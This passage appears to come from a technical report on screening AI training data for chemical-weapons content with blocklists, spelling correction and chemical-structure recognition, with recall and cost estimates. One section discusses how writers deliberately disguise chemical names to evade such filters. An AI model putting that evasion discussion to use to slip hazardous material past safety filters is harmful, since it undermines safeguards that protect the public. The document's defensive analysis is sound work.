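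Many languages with non-Latin scripts borrow the sound of a foreign name. The Chinese for caffeine, 咖啡因, is read *kāfēiyīn*. A program can't always recover the English name from the sound, because the original word may not have been English. ATA's *The Characterization of Chemistry*, a translators' presentation, explains that Japanese took chemical terms from German, Dutch and English. Selenium is セレン (*seren*) in Japanese, after the German *Selen*, so a search for the sound of "selenium" would miss it.

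Transliteration into the Latin alphabet also produces multiple spellings. The Russian word for "benzoic", бензойная, becomes "benzoynaya" in one system and "benzojnaja" in another. Russian endings change with a word's role in the sentence, so "of benzoic acid" is бензойной кислоты. An exact search for the dictionary form would miss that phrase, but a search for the stems, бензойн and кислот, would find both forms. Summers (1961) was working on a program that would translate the stem of a Russian chemical name and record its ending as a separate code, and warned that chemists don't always follow their own naming rules.

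Blocklist tools usually match whole words, so that "tin" doesn't match "setting", but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. A tool that expects a space or punctuation mark on each side of a name will therefore miss most mentions in those languages. If the tool accepts a match anywhere in the text, it will find names inside longer names. For example, 乙醇 (ethanol) occurs inside 苯乙醇 (phenylethanol). Choosing the longest name that fits at each point avoids this, provided the longer name is on the list.

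German causes a milder version of the problem because it joins nouns into single words. A whole-word search for *Koffein* doesn't find *Koffeingehalt* ("caffeine content"). German text may also replace "ä" with "ae" or lose the dots altogether, so *Benzoesäure* has at least three likely spellings. A filter can reduce such variation by converting both the text and the blocklist to one form before comparing them. LeadMine does some of this by changing "œ" to "oe" and converting several kinds of quotation mark to an apostrophe.

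Sayle's translation work treated British and American names separately because their spellings can differ, as with "sulphuric acid" and "sulfuric acid". Chinese can have entirely different words for the same chemical. Acetic acid is 醋酸 ("vinegar acid") in Sayle and Lowe's examples and 乙酸 in those of Xu and colleagues, so a list needs both.

### Recall in another language

Sayle and Lowe provide a rare direct comparison of recall in two languages. They took a Chinese patent that lists 168 specific compounds in one of its claims and has an English equivalent. They then counted how many of the compounds LeadMine recognised in each version:

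| Text | Compounds found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English patent | 144 | 85.7% |
| Chinese patent, NextMove's translation rules | 71 | 42% |
| The same, without correcting scanning errors | 9 | 5.4% |
| Chinese patent, Lexichem's translation | 5 | 3% |
| Chinese patent, Google Translate | 0 | 0% |

Language and scanning errors both contributed to the gap. The Chinese text came from scanned pages, and the scanning software often misread 甲, the character that marks a methyl group, as the similar 曱. Lexichem's 3% is far below its 98% on clean names, but scanning errors must explain some of that difference. Sayle and Lowe estimated that with good scanning, LeadMine could retrieve about half as many names from Chinese as from English. In a second patent with 57 compounds, LeadMine found 88% in the English version and at most 7% in the Chinese version, whichever program read the page images.

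These figures are weak evidence about a present-day filter. Sayle and Lowe were testing their own company's product on a few patents, and general machine translation has improved greatly since 2012. The patents' long systematic names are also the hardest kind to translate. A scanner has fewer chances to misread an everyday name of two or three characters, and the name needs no translation if it is on the list. For the best-known warfare agents, a short list of everyday names in each language would probably recover far more than these figures suggest.

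Research on finding chemical names has concentrated on English. In *Deep learning with language models improves named entity recognition for PharmaCoNER*, a paper on Spanish text, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) noted that researchers had made only a few limited attempts in other languages. The training data in *Deep Ignorance* was English web text, so O'Brien and colleagues' results don't show how their filter would do on other languages. A developer who reused an English blocklist on a multilingual collection could get a misleadingly high overall score. If recall were 90% on English documents and 20% on the rest, overall recall would be 83% on a test set that was nine-tenths English and 55% on one that was half English.

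Some foreign documents will contain English terms anyway. Xu and colleagues report that most chemistry journals in China ask for abstracts in both English and Chinese, and that some editors want English chemical names in the main text. CAS numbers and InChIKeys are the same in every language, although they are rare in prose. Forum posts and popular articles are less likely to contain English terms or these identifiers. For languages without a checked list, a developer could skip the blocklist and run a multilingual classifier on every document. This would take more computation per document, but it would not depend on having a complete list of names.

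## How much recall is lost to misspelling, scanning errors and disguise?

A filter can miss a name on its blocklist because a typist dropped a letter or a scanner misread one. *Advances in Automatic Chemical Spelling Correction* (Sayle and Lowe, 2012) gives a sample of misspellings of "pyrimidine", a common ring of carbon and nitrogen atoms, from US patents issued between January and May 2012: "pryimidine", "pyrmidine", "pyrimdine", "pyrimidne", "pyrimidinc" and "pyridmidine". An exact search for "pyrimidine" finds none of them.

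Errors in a chemical's name usually reduce a filter's recall less than their frequency suggests, because most documents about a chemical mention it more than once. They reduce recall much more when the same error is repeated throughout a document.

### How often chemical names contain errors

Most of the measurements come from drug patents. Sayle and colleagues ran NextMove's spelling corrector, CaffeineFix, on 50 US patents for well-known drugs. It found 17,563 chemical terms and corrected 2,140 of them (12.2%). The rate was 23% for names of complete molecules, many of them systematic, and 9% for everyday and drug names from a dictionary. Sayle and Lowe later ran a newer version on 145,473 US patents. It corrected 16% of 4.06 million systematic names and 7% of 1.09 million drug names.

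The tool's developers ran both tests without a hand-made list of the names actually present. The percentages are shares of what the software found, so they leave out names too garbled to repair and include wrong corrections as successes. Sayle and Lowe's conclusion that correction "typically improves recall by about 20-40%" has the same limits. This increase is relative, so 20% would take recall from 70% to 84%. In their test, correction raised the number of systematic names found by 19%.

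Long names are more likely to contain errors. If a scanner misread one character in a hundred at random, it would read the eight letters of "caffeine" correctly 92% of the time, but caffeine's 47-character systematic name only 62% of the time and its InChIKey 76%. Sayle, Xie and Muresan (2012), in *Improved Chemical Text Mining of Patents with Infinite Dictionaries*, give length as one reason systematic names are so prone to scanning and spelling errors. Names that break across two lines of print are also harder to match.

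Errors can hide every important name in a document. Sayle and colleagues read one international patent by hand and picked out 20 names of pharmaceutical interest. Two services that index the chemicals in patents, IBM's and SureChem, had none of them, mainly because of the many typing and scanning errors in the plain text. Lexichem, which converts names to structures, could handle all 20 once the names were corrected. The team chose this patent as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. In a conference abstract, however, Sayle and colleagues describe errors in patent offices' text as a bigger obstacle than any weakness in the conversion software.

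Human annotators mark far fewer errors in patents than the software corrects. For the *Annotated Chemical Patent Corpus*, Akhondi, Klenner and colleagues (2014) had four groups of annotators mark the chemicals, diseases and drug targets in English-language patents, along with spelling mistakes and false line breaks. In 47 patents that at least three groups read, there were 1,189 spelling mistakes and 36,537 marked terms, or about 3.3 mistakes per 100 terms. One group read all 198 patents in the final collection and marked 4,403 mistakes and 400,125 terms, or 1.1 per 100.

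Part of the gap arises because the corpus includes diseases and drug targets, whose often short, familiar names lower its error rate. But even if all 1,189 mistakes had been in the 14,377 terms that the corpus classes as systematic or everyday chemical names, the rate would be 8.3%, about half of Sayle and Lowe's 16%. Readers also overlook missing letters, while software corrects stray hyphens that a chemist would hardly notice. The two sets of patents differ too, although the corpus includes 32 of the 50 that Sayle and colleagues used. The software's count is probably the better guide for a filter that needs an exact match, because a stray hyphen prevents a match just as a wrong letter does.

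Error rates may differ in other kinds of text. PubMed abstracts contain so few errors that Lowe and Sayle allowed LeadMine only the most predictable corrections there. About 26% of web search terms contain misspellings, according to an estimate in a 2017 review by Krallinger, Rabal and colleagues, *Information Retrieval and Text Mining Technologies for Chemistry*. Web pages probably fall between the two, since people check them more carefully than search queries. A collection that includes scanned books and reports will have more errors than one made only of web pages.

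### Making characters uniform

Some names fail to match even though they contain no mistake. The mark after the second N in N,N'-dimethylurea can be a straight apostrophe, a curly quotation mark, a backtick or a prime sign, and a computer stores each as a different character. Converting these variants to one form, as LeadMine does, is called character normalisation.

LeadMine also removes formatting. A web page may store the formula for water with subscript tags, as `H<sub>2</sub>O`, which LeadMine reduces to `H2O`. LeadMine records each character's original position, so a filter that deletes passages can still cut the right one. It handles Greek letters differently, by adding a second entry that begins with "α-" for a name that begins with "alpha-".

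A filter should always normalise text, because normalisation needs only one pass and rarely creates false matches. However, Akhondi (2018) warns in *Text Mining for Chemical Compounds* that errors at this stage carry into every later step. For example, software that assumes the wrong character encoding can turn a Greek letter into two or three meaningless symbols.

### Counting edits

Normalisation can't restore a missing letter, so software also needs to measure how far a misspelling is from a real name. The usual measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. "Cafeine" is one edit from "caffeine". "Caffiene" is two, or one if the measure also allows a swap of neighbouring letters, as Sayle and Lowe's does.

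To find names within a given distance, CaffeineFix walks through the same kind of character tree that an exact search uses, but carries an allowance of edits. With the small tree for methane, ethane and propane and an allowance of one, the misspelling "etane" goes like this:

1. The letters e and t match. The tree then continues with h, but the text continues with a.
2. The program supposes that the writer left out the h, which uses up the allowance. The remaining letters, a, n and e, all match, so it reports "ethane".
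3. It backs up and supposes that the a is a misprint for h, or an extra letter. Either way the next letter doesn't match, and it has no allowance left.
4. It also tries edits at other points. Supposing a missing m at the start takes it towards "methane", but it fails at the h.

With an allowance of two, many of the failed paths would still have an edit to spend, and each would branch again.

Krallinger and colleagues describe another approach, which groups words by sound. The web tool ChemSpell, for example, turns "ph" into "f", so "sulphur" and "sulfur" get the same key. This helps match misspellings by people who spell by ear, but not scanning errors that confuse letters of similar shape.

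### Cheaper edits for likely errors

Plain edit distance gives every error the same weight, but some errors are more common than others. Scanners confuse the digit 1 with the letters l and I, read "rn" as "m" and insert spaces, and line breaks leave hyphens in the middle of words. A corrector can give these errors less weight, or none. Sayle and Lowe give no weight to corrections such as deleting a space, deleting a hyphen where the name shouldn't have one, and changing "rn" to "m" or the letter l to the digit 1.

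In "lH-ben zimidazole", a corruption of "1H-benzimidazole", the letter l replaces the digit 1 and there is a stray space. Plain edit distance counts two errors. If the corrector counts neither, the distance is zero, and its full error limit remains for a real spelling mistake elsewhere in the name. Lowe and Sayle also gave less weight to common typing slips such as "floro" for "fluoro". According to NextMove Software's *CaffeineFix* page, users can adjust the weights, for example so that deleting a hyphen counts less in text with page breaks.

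The penalty for an edit can also depend on the surrounding letters. "Pyrole" is one edit from both "pyrrole" and "pyrone", which are different chemicals. NextMove Software's *ChemSpider and CaffeineFix* explains that the corrector chooses "pyrrole" because dropping one of a pair of double letters is a far more likely error. A training-data filter has less need to choose, because it can send the document to the classifier if either candidate is on the blocklist.

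### False corrections

A corrector also changes words that were already right. Sayle and colleagues found that it turned "herein" into "heroin", "aspiring" into "aspirin" and "cranium" into "uranium", each with a single edit. They ran the corrector over an ordinary English dictionary and used the words it changed to make a list of about 450 that it must leave alone.

Such a list protects single words but not phrases. The corrector doesn't count deleting a space as an edit, so it can join several words and treat them as one name. In Sayle and Lowe's examples, "be that the line" became the drug methantheline, and "park on a zone" became parconazole. Without its spaces, each phrase differs from the drug's name by two letters. A filter could avoid most of these errors by allowing only one edit besides deleted spaces, or by not joining ordinary English words.

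Spelling correction causes more false matches with short terms. "GB" is one edit from KB, MB and TB, so correction would make the most ambiguous codes on the blocklist match even more text about computers. LeadMine lets the user turn correction off for a particular dictionary or set a minimum length for names it may correct. A filter would work better with correction off for all the military codes and for CAS numbers.

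Some errors produce another valid name. If a scanner turns 2-chlorobutane into 1-chlorobutane, the result is a real chemical and a spelling corrector has nothing to fix. Sayle and Lowe ran the converter OPSIN on the 650,005 names that they had corrected, before and after the correction:

| What OPSIN did | Share |
|---|---|
| Converted the name only after correction | 41.6% |
| Gave the same structure before and after | 28.0% |
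| Converted it neither before nor after | 17.9% |
| Gave different structures before and after | 10.8% |
| Converted the name only before correction | 1.8% |

OPSIN can handle some small errors by itself, which probably explains much of the second row. In the 10.8% of cases where the structures differ, at least one must be wrong, with no warning to a filter that compares structures. Sayle and Lowe judged the overall effect "overwhelmingly positive", but they did not check how many of the new structures matched what the patents' authors meant.

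### What correction costs in computing time

Correction gets expensive quickly as the allowance grows. Sayle and colleagues published run times for four settings:

| Corrections allowed | Names extracted | Drugs found | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,687 | 14 | 3.7 seconds |
| Free ones only | 16,850 | 18 | 5.5 seconds |
| One further edit | 19,307 | 20 | 130 seconds |
| Two further edits | 21,250 | 21 | 163 minutes 36 seconds |

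The talk does not define the columns or name the set of patents, so these headings are the most likely reading. The drugs it lists as found all belong to the 50 US patents, not to a second benchmark of 30 drugs it also mentions. "Drugs found" seems to count the patents in which the software recovered the exact structure of the marketed drug. The totals differ from the 17,563 terms reported elsewhere in the talk, so the settings were probably different.

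The free corrections are clearly worthwhile, since they found four more drugs in under two extra seconds. Allowing one further edit found two more and took about two minutes. Allowing a second edit found one more and took another two hours and 41 minutes. It also produced 10% more names, but the table doesn't show how many of those were real.

At these speeds, a single machine would take about 34 years to process O'Brien and colleagues' 410 million documents with one-edit correction, and some 2,500 years with two-edit correction, if each document were as long as a patent. Most web pages are much shorter, computers are faster now, and developers have many machines, but two-edit correction against a full chemical grammar still looks too slow for the first stage of a cascade.

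A filter that looks only for listed names can avoid most of this loss. An eight-letter name has about 440 misspellings within one edit, counting a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit. A developer could generate them all in advance, remove any that are real words or other chemicals, and add the rest to the blocklist. For 1,000 such names that makes about 440,000 strings, which would barely slow a search that uses a character tree. The method doesn't help with unlisted systematic names, which are also the most likely to contain an error.

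### From mentions to documents

A simple formula turns mention recall into document recall. Suppose a document mentions listed chemicals n times, and the matcher recognises each mention with probability r, independently of the others. It misses any one mention with probability 1 − r, and all of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A filter that acts on a single hit therefore has a document recall of

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

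A filter that requires two hits also misses documents with exactly one. The single hit can be any of the n mentions, and the other n − 1 must all be misses, so the probability of exactly one hit is n × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹. Document recall under the two-hit rule is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ − n × r × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

For three mentions and r = 0.85, the chance of missing all three is 0.15³, or 0.3%, and the chance of exactly one hit is 3 × 0.85 × 0.15², or 5.7%. Document recall is 99.7% under the one-hit rule and 93.9% under the two-hit rule. The same calculation for other cases gives:

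| Mentions | One hit, r = 0.85 | Two hits, r = 0.85 | One hit, r = 0.6 | Two hits, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 72.3% | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.3% |

An r of 0.85 is close to the share of systematic names that Sayle and Lowe found free of errors. The share for drug names was 0.93, which gives 98.6% recall for documents with three mentions under the two-hit rule. On this model, accidental misspelling of everyday names reduces recall only slightly, unless the documents mention the chemical only once or twice and the filter needs two hits. These values of r include only losses from errors. Names missing from the list lower r further, as they lower the recall figures for name taggers.

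The number of mentions, n, depends on how a filter counts. If it requires two different terms, ten mentions of "caffeine" count as one, so n is the number of different listed names in the document and r is the chance of catching each name at least once. A page that uses only one listed name never meets that requirement, even if the name is spelled correctly.

### Errors that repeat

The formulas assume that misses are independent, but misses are often correlated because writers repeat their misspellings and a bad scan damages a whole document. If every mention in a document has the same error, document recall under the one-hit rule is only r, however many times the name occurs.

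Most collections will contain documents of mixed quality. Suppose one document in ten is a bad scan, and the matcher recognises 10% of mentions in the bad scans and 93.3% in the other documents. Average mention recall is still 85%. With three mentions per document, the one-hit rule finds nearly all of the good documents but only 27% of the bad ones. Overall it finds 92.7% and misses 7.3%, compared with 0.3% missed if errors were independent. The two-hit rule finds 89.1% overall, compared with 93.9% if errors were independent, and only 3% of the bad scans.

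Sayle and Lowe's figures suggest that real errors cluster. They found that 16% of all mentions needed correction. When they counted each name only once per patent, which gave 1.8 million pairs of a patent and a name, the share rose to 21%. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, it would have fallen, because a name that appears several times in a patent would usually be spelled correctly at least once. This reading assumes that a pair counts as corrected only if the patent never spells the name correctly, which the slides imply but do not state.

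Repeated errors are one explanation for the excess. Another is that long names are often mentioned only once and are more likely to contain an error. False corrections could also contribute, since a phrase that happens to resemble a drug name will seldom recur. All three make the simple formula too optimistic, at least for systematic names.

One misread character can spoil many names at once, as it did in the scanned Chinese patent that Sayle and Lowe tested. A developer who finds such a pattern can correct it everywhere with one rule. Because the filter misses the affected documents, finding the pattern requires someone to read a random sample of scanned chemistry text.

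Listing several kinds of identifier for each chemical also helps. Someone who always misspells an everyday name may still copy the CAS number correctly, and a habitual typo in one name doesn't affect a different name. This helps less with bad scans, which damage all the text on the page. A developer could estimate how garbled a document is, for instance from the share of words that appear in no dictionary, and send any garbled text that looks like chemistry straight to the classifier.

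### Deliberate disguise

Scanning errors occur regardless of what is on a blocklist, but people disguise names to get past the blocklist or a similar filter on a forum or marketplace. They can see which spellings get through and keep using them. In their documents, r may be close to zero even if the matcher recognises 95% of mentions elsewhere, and a document with ten mentions is then no easier to catch than a document with one. Making the matcher more tolerant of likely errors offers little protection, since these writers have no reason to make likely errors.

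The patent figures therefore don't show how well a filter would catch disguised names. Sayle and Lowe's 16% and the corpus's 1.1–3.3% measure accidental errors in documents whose writers wanted patent offices to be able to read them. Krallinger and colleagues' review covers typing, phonetic and scanning errors in its section on spelling correction, but not disguise. It is unclear whether anyone has published figures for disguised chemical names.

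It is also unclear how much text in a web crawl is disguised. Most writing that names a warfare agent is probably news, history, science or government material, whose authors want readers to find it. Disguised documents are likely to be rare, but they may come from people with something to hide more often than other documents do, so counting every document equally could understate their importance.

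Widening the matcher to catch disguised names would flag more ordinary words and take more computing time, as correcting by two or more edits does. A classifier relies less on names, because the rest of the passage may still show what it is about, but it would have to score every document, not only those the blocklist flags. A developer worried about disguised names would have to test the whole pipeline with people trying to get text past it, and repeat the test whenever the filter or the writers' habits change.

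## What happens when the identifier is inside an image?

Chemists often identify a molecule by drawing it. A paper may label the drawing "compound 12" and use only that label in the text. Photographs of bottles, slides and printed pages can also contain names that a string search can't find. How much this matters for a training-data filter depends on what the developer does with images.

### Text-only and mixed collections

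In a text-only collection, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues used, the developer discards the images before training. The filter misses the drawn molecule, but the model isn't trained on it either. The remaining text could still be a problem if it describes a procedure for "compound 12" in useful detail. In a cascade, that text would reach the classifier only if the document also contained blocklist terms.

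When developers scan paper documents and convert them to text, the printed names are kept, with the scanning errors described earlier, but the drawings are usually lost. Tariq, Ylipää and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Benchmark Evaluation of Chemical Structure Extraction from Patents* that patents seldom include machine-readable structure files and that the full-text versions typically leave the structures out. Some converters, such as the commercial tool Mathpix, can turn a drawing into a SMILES string. A developer who used Mathpix would add structures to the text, where the model could learn from them and only structure matching would find them. It is unclear how often the converters behind large training collections convert drawings this way.

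When a model trains on images as well as text, it can learn from a drawing, but string matching checks only the caption and any surrounding text. Captions are short, so many will contain one listed name or none, and a rule that requires two matches would let them through.

Rough evidence from patents suggests that text seldom makes up for an unread drawing. For *PatCID*, a database of molecules drawn in patents, Morin, Weber and colleagues (2024) searched older databases for a random sample of 200 such molecules. Google Patents had found 73 from images and only ten more from names in the text. SureChEMBL had found 44 from images and three more from text. Both databases had no chemical data for many of the patents, which explains some of the misses. Patents also often draw hundreds of molecules without naming them, whereas a document about a well-known warfare agent will probably name it somewhere.

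### How software reads a drawing

In the usual way of drawing molecules, each line is a bond, and every corner or line end without a letter is a carbon atom. Acetone, the solvent in nail polish remover, looks like a Y whose stem is a double line ending in the letter O.

Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2020), in *A review of optical chemical structure recognition tools*, found that most tools up to then worked by hand-written rules. The first complete one, Kekulé, came out in 1992, according to *GraphReco*, and the open-source program OSRA later automated the whole process. For acetone, a tool of this kind works roughly like this:

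1. It converts the image to pure black and white.
2. It traces the dark marks as straight lines. Here it finds two single strokes and a pair of parallel ones.
3. It uses character recognition to read the letter O.
4. It applies rules of geometry. Two close parallel strokes are one double bond, and unlabelled ends and corners are carbon atoms.
5. It joins the atoms and bonds into a structure and writes the SMILES `CC(=O)C`.

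A broken line or a speck of dirt can cause an error in any of these steps. *COMO* (2026) reports that such tools are much less accurate on real patents and papers, because scanning marks, abbreviations and unfamiliar drawing styles violate the tools' fixed assumptions.

Newer tools use neural networks, which learn from millions of drawings paired with the correct structures. Much of this training material is synthetic, because software can draw any molecule in a database. In DECIMER, one part of the network turns the image into numbers, and another uses them to write a SMILES string piece by piece. MolScribe predicts the atoms and their positions, then the bonds between them. Ordinary chemistry software writes the string from this prediction.

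OCSRGlyph, a network described in *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues, 2026), works like DECIMER. It has about 94 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Its developers noticed that most of its remaining errors involved molecules where the arrangement of atoms in space matters, so they gave it extra training on such molecules.

### How accurate the tools are

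The usual score is exact match, the share of drawings where the software's structure is identical to the correct one. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the main tools on the same images, between 331 and 500 of each kind. The degraded images are clean drawings with artificial noise added to imitate poor scans.

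| Tool | Clean, software-drawn | Degraded | US patents | Journal figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECIMER | 95.8% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 29.6% |
| MolScribe | 71.6% | 27.2% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| MolNexTR | 80.2% | 34.0% | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| OCSRGlyph | 78.4% | 36.2% | 92.8% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.1V, trained further by Guan and colleagues | 73.4% | not tested | 84.8% | 59.8% |

A high score on clean drawings is a poor predictor of performance on real documents. DECIMER leads the first column by a wide margin and comes last in the fourth. One of Guan and colleagues' own models, trained only on synthetic images, read 95% of clean drawings but only 15% of journal figures. Making real drawings about a tenth of its training set raised the journal score to 37%.

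Journal figures can be harder still. *MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,029 drawings from 820 recent chemistry papers. MolScribe scored highest on them, at 41.1%, and DECIMER scored 22.8%. The researchers chose the drawings to cover a wide range of difficulties, including coloured backgrounds, stray arrows and unusual bonds, so a random sample of journal drawings would probably give higher scores.

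Tariq and colleagues' study is the closest to a filter's task, because they wanted to screen patents for hazardous chemicals. Experts compared each tool's output with the original image for 309 structures. DECIMER got 242 right, MolScribe 234 and Mathpix 229 (74% to 78%). None of the tools read any of the 15 drawings that showed a family of molecules, in which labels such as R mark the parts that vary. Textbooks and treaty guides may well use such drawings for entries that cover a family of chemicals. Andonian and colleagues built their second model, MarkushGlyph, for drawings of this kind.

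Recognition software remains weak on hand-drawn structures. *Atom-Level Optical Chemical Structure Recognition with Limited Supervision* (2024) concluded that reading them reliably was still a challenge, and Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2024) redesigned DECIMER for them in *Advancements in hand-drawn chemical structure recognition through an enhanced DECIMER architecture*. Guan and colleagues report scores of 82–90% on a test set they describe as hand-drawn, but Yang and colleagues list the same set as patent images, so those scores are poor evidence of how well software reads hand-drawn structures.

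General vision-language models, which take images and text together, have done worse than the best specialist tools. On Yang and colleagues' drawings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.1%, better than DECIMER but well below MolScribe, while GPT-5 scored 19.7% and GPT-4o 7.9%. In *GTR-CoT* (2025), GPT-4o scored no more than 1.6% on two other sets. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Extra training can close the gap. The GLM-4.1V model in the table, which began as a general vision-language model, was statistically level with MolScribe on journal figures. *MolSight* (2026) reports a vision-language model that beats the specialist tools.

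A model that can't tell which molecule a drawing shows will probably learn little about that molecule from it, so unfiltered drawings in training data pose a greater risk as models get better at reading structures.

### One wrong atom

An exact match requires software to read every atom and bond in the image correctly. Caffeine has 14 atoms other than hydrogen and 15 bonds between those atoms. If software read each of these 29 correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole molecule right only about 75% of the time. Many warfare agents are fairly small molecules, so software may read them more accurately than the large drug molecules common in patents.

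A single error in reading a drawing usually gives a different molecule, so the failure isn't obvious. Yang and colleagues show DECIMER reading "Ph", the abbreviation for a ring of six carbon atoms, as "Pb", the symbol for lead. Guan and colleagues' model trained only on synthetic data produced a chemically valid structure for 72% of journal figures, but only 15% were correct. A filter that compared these structures with a list would mostly find no match, with no sign that it had misread the drawing. False alarms would be rare, because a misreading would have to match a listed chemical by chance.

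Ignoring the arrangement of atoms in space, as a match on the first block of the InChIKey does, recovers many of the misses with almost no drawback. This raises MolScribe's score from 76.6% to 92.8% on US patents and from 58.3% to 64.6% on journal figures.

A broader filter also matches structures that are merely similar. The usual measure is Tanimoto similarity. Software lists the small fragments in each molecule, then divides the number the two molecules share by the number found in either. Two molecules with 20 fragments each, 15 of them shared, score 15/25, or 0.6. Identical molecules score 1.

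A filter would need a low similarity threshold to catch the misread drawings. ChemVLM-26B, a chemistry model that Guan and colleagues also tested, had an average similarity of 0.93 on US patents, but 82% of its answers scored a full 1, so the other 18% must have averaged about 0.6. On journal figures, the average was 0.65 and 52% scored 1, so the rest must have averaged below 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would already match many related but harmless chemicals, and at 0.3 it would match a great many unrelated ones.

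Another approach is to look for parts of a molecule without rebuilding the whole. *SubGrapher* (Morin, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) searches the picture for 1,534 functional groups (small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical character) and 27 carbon patterns. On 341 drawings from Japanese patents, many of poor quality, it found exactly the right set of groups in 83%. This approach suits family entries, because members of a family share a core. The same groups can also occur in pesticides and flame retardants, so a filter would flag those drawings too.

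SubGrapher's search test illustrates the false-alarm problem. The researchers took five ordinary molecules, including camphor and limonene, and collected 500 close relatives of each from PubChem. They distorted drawings of these relatives and then searched for particular molecules among them. On average the right drawing ranked between 73rd and 110th, depending on the set, compared with around 250th for random guessing. A filter would have had to accept a hundred or more wrong drawings to be fairly sure of catching the right one. Drawings on the open web are much less alike, so the false-alarm rate there would be lower, but they also vastly outnumber the drawings a developer wants to remove.

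### What it would cost to read every image

PatCID is the best public guide to running such software at scale. Its pipeline found the drawings on 93.5 million patent pages, sorted them by type and read the molecules. On a random sample, the first step found 86.3% of the drawings, the second kept 84.6% of the single molecules and the third read 63.0% of those correctly, so the whole pipeline extracted 46.0% correctly. Replacing the last step with MolScribe, which read 75.9% of the same drawings correctly, would raise this to about 55%. MolScribe may have had an advantage because some of the test images were in its training data. On a second sample with more old and non-US patents, it read 62.7% correctly.

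The pipeline took 8.0 seconds to search a page and 12.8 seconds to read a drawing, using four threads of an ordinary processor. Safety filtering left 118.6 million images in the pool for *MONET* (2026), an open dataset of images and captions. If every image needed both steps, processing them would take 78 years with one four-thread process, or about two years and five months on a server running 32 at once, as PatCID's did. At an assumed rent of $5 an hour, the server would cost about $107,000. Processing two billion images would cost about $1.8 million.

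Most web images are photographs, so a developer would not run both steps on all of them. If one image in a hundred contained a chemical drawing, the first step would still run on every image but the second would run on very few, and the cost for 118.6 million images would fall to about $42,000. A small classifier that separated line drawings from photographs could lower the cost much further. Graphics processors should also be faster than the processors behind the 2024 figures used here. Large vision-language models would be slower than the specialist tools, so they make more sense for checking drawings that have already been flagged.

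Ordinary text recognition may be a better tool to add first. It would turn printed names on labels, slides and photographed pages into text that the filter can check against the existing blocklist, without having to interpret chemical structures.

### What developers filter images for

A search of research papers found no developer that says it filters training images for chemical content. The search did not cover system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, so such a statement may exist. The published image filters target other content. *MONET*'s filters discard an image as sexual if any one of several detectors flags it. *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* (2025) describes separate image and text classifiers that screened 558,000 image-caption pairs for hate, nudity and violence.

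According to *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on a moderation model, the range is narrow partly because unsafe images are much harder to collect than unsafe text and public image datasets cover fewer kinds of harm. The model's image categories include violence, hate and illegal content, and its training set has about one sample with images for every ten with text alone.

*Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) describes an image generator whose training data was filtered using a few dozen examples of unwanted images, including QR codes. Its developers searched the data for similar-looking images and deleted them. A developer could find chemical drawings this way, but probably not drawings of one particular chemical, because quite different molecules look alike when drawn. The search could pick out images for a structure reader to check. Without the reader, the developer would have to delete every chemical drawing,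 and the model would lose a great deal of harmless chemistry along with the few drawings of warfare agents.

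## How well do term lists work in published training-data filters?

Two published studies have tested term lists for filtering out dangerous scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered only for biology. Their list found 98% of the documents it was meant to find, but most of those documents closely resembled the papers that supplied its terms. Chen and colleagues filtered for CBRN subjects together and tried a list of harmful names, but they did not publish its recall. Neither study shows how much a list of chemical names would find on the open web.

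### Drawing a blocklist from papers

O'Brien and colleagues had no official list like the CWC's annex to copy. They started from papers that experts had collected for WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. The WMDP collection has 24,453 papers on the benchmark's biology topics, the target papers, and 66,360 on general biology. The researchers turned 15,231 of the target papers into a blocklist like this:

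1. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to extract the specialised terms from each paper. The prompt told it to leave out ordinary words and terms that the pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown".
2. They prompted the same model to look at each term by itself and judge whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. They kept a term only if target papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences. They chose 40% by trying several values on a separate set of labelled documents.

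This left 6,178 terms. In a similar list for decaffeination, the last step would keep "green beans" if it appeared in 40 papers on decaffeination and 60 on other coffee topics, a score of 40%. It would drop "arabica" if it appeared in 50 and 150, a score of 25%. General biology papers outnumber the target papers, so a term equally common in both groups would score 20–27%, depending on which papers are counted. A term at the 40% limit is roughly twice as common in target papers as in general biology papers.

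Many of the surviving terms are ordinary laboratory vocabulary. A published random sample of 100 includes firefly luciferase, an enzyme that biologists use as a glowing marker, and Taq DNA polymerase, a standard reagent for copying DNA. One such term is weak evidence of what a document is about, which is a good reason to require two. The two-term rule still flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of those in a shorter second training phase, which used more scientific text.

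### What the 98% recall measures

O'Brien and colleagues scored the blocklist on two sets of documents. The counts below are for their test split.

| Documents | On target | Not on target | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 12,884 | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages | 10,809 | 19,521 | 98.2% | 44.0% |

Only 2,444 of the 9,782 target documents in the first row are original papers. The researchers produced the rest by having a smaller Llama model rewrite each paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, to add variety. The prompts for the article and the lecture required it to keep all the technical terminology, so most of the blocklisted strings probably remained.

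The test papers were not used to compile the terms, so the 98% is a fair measure of how well terms from one group of papers can be used to find other papers that the same experts chose on the same topics. But someone explaining the same biology on a forum might use few of those terms.

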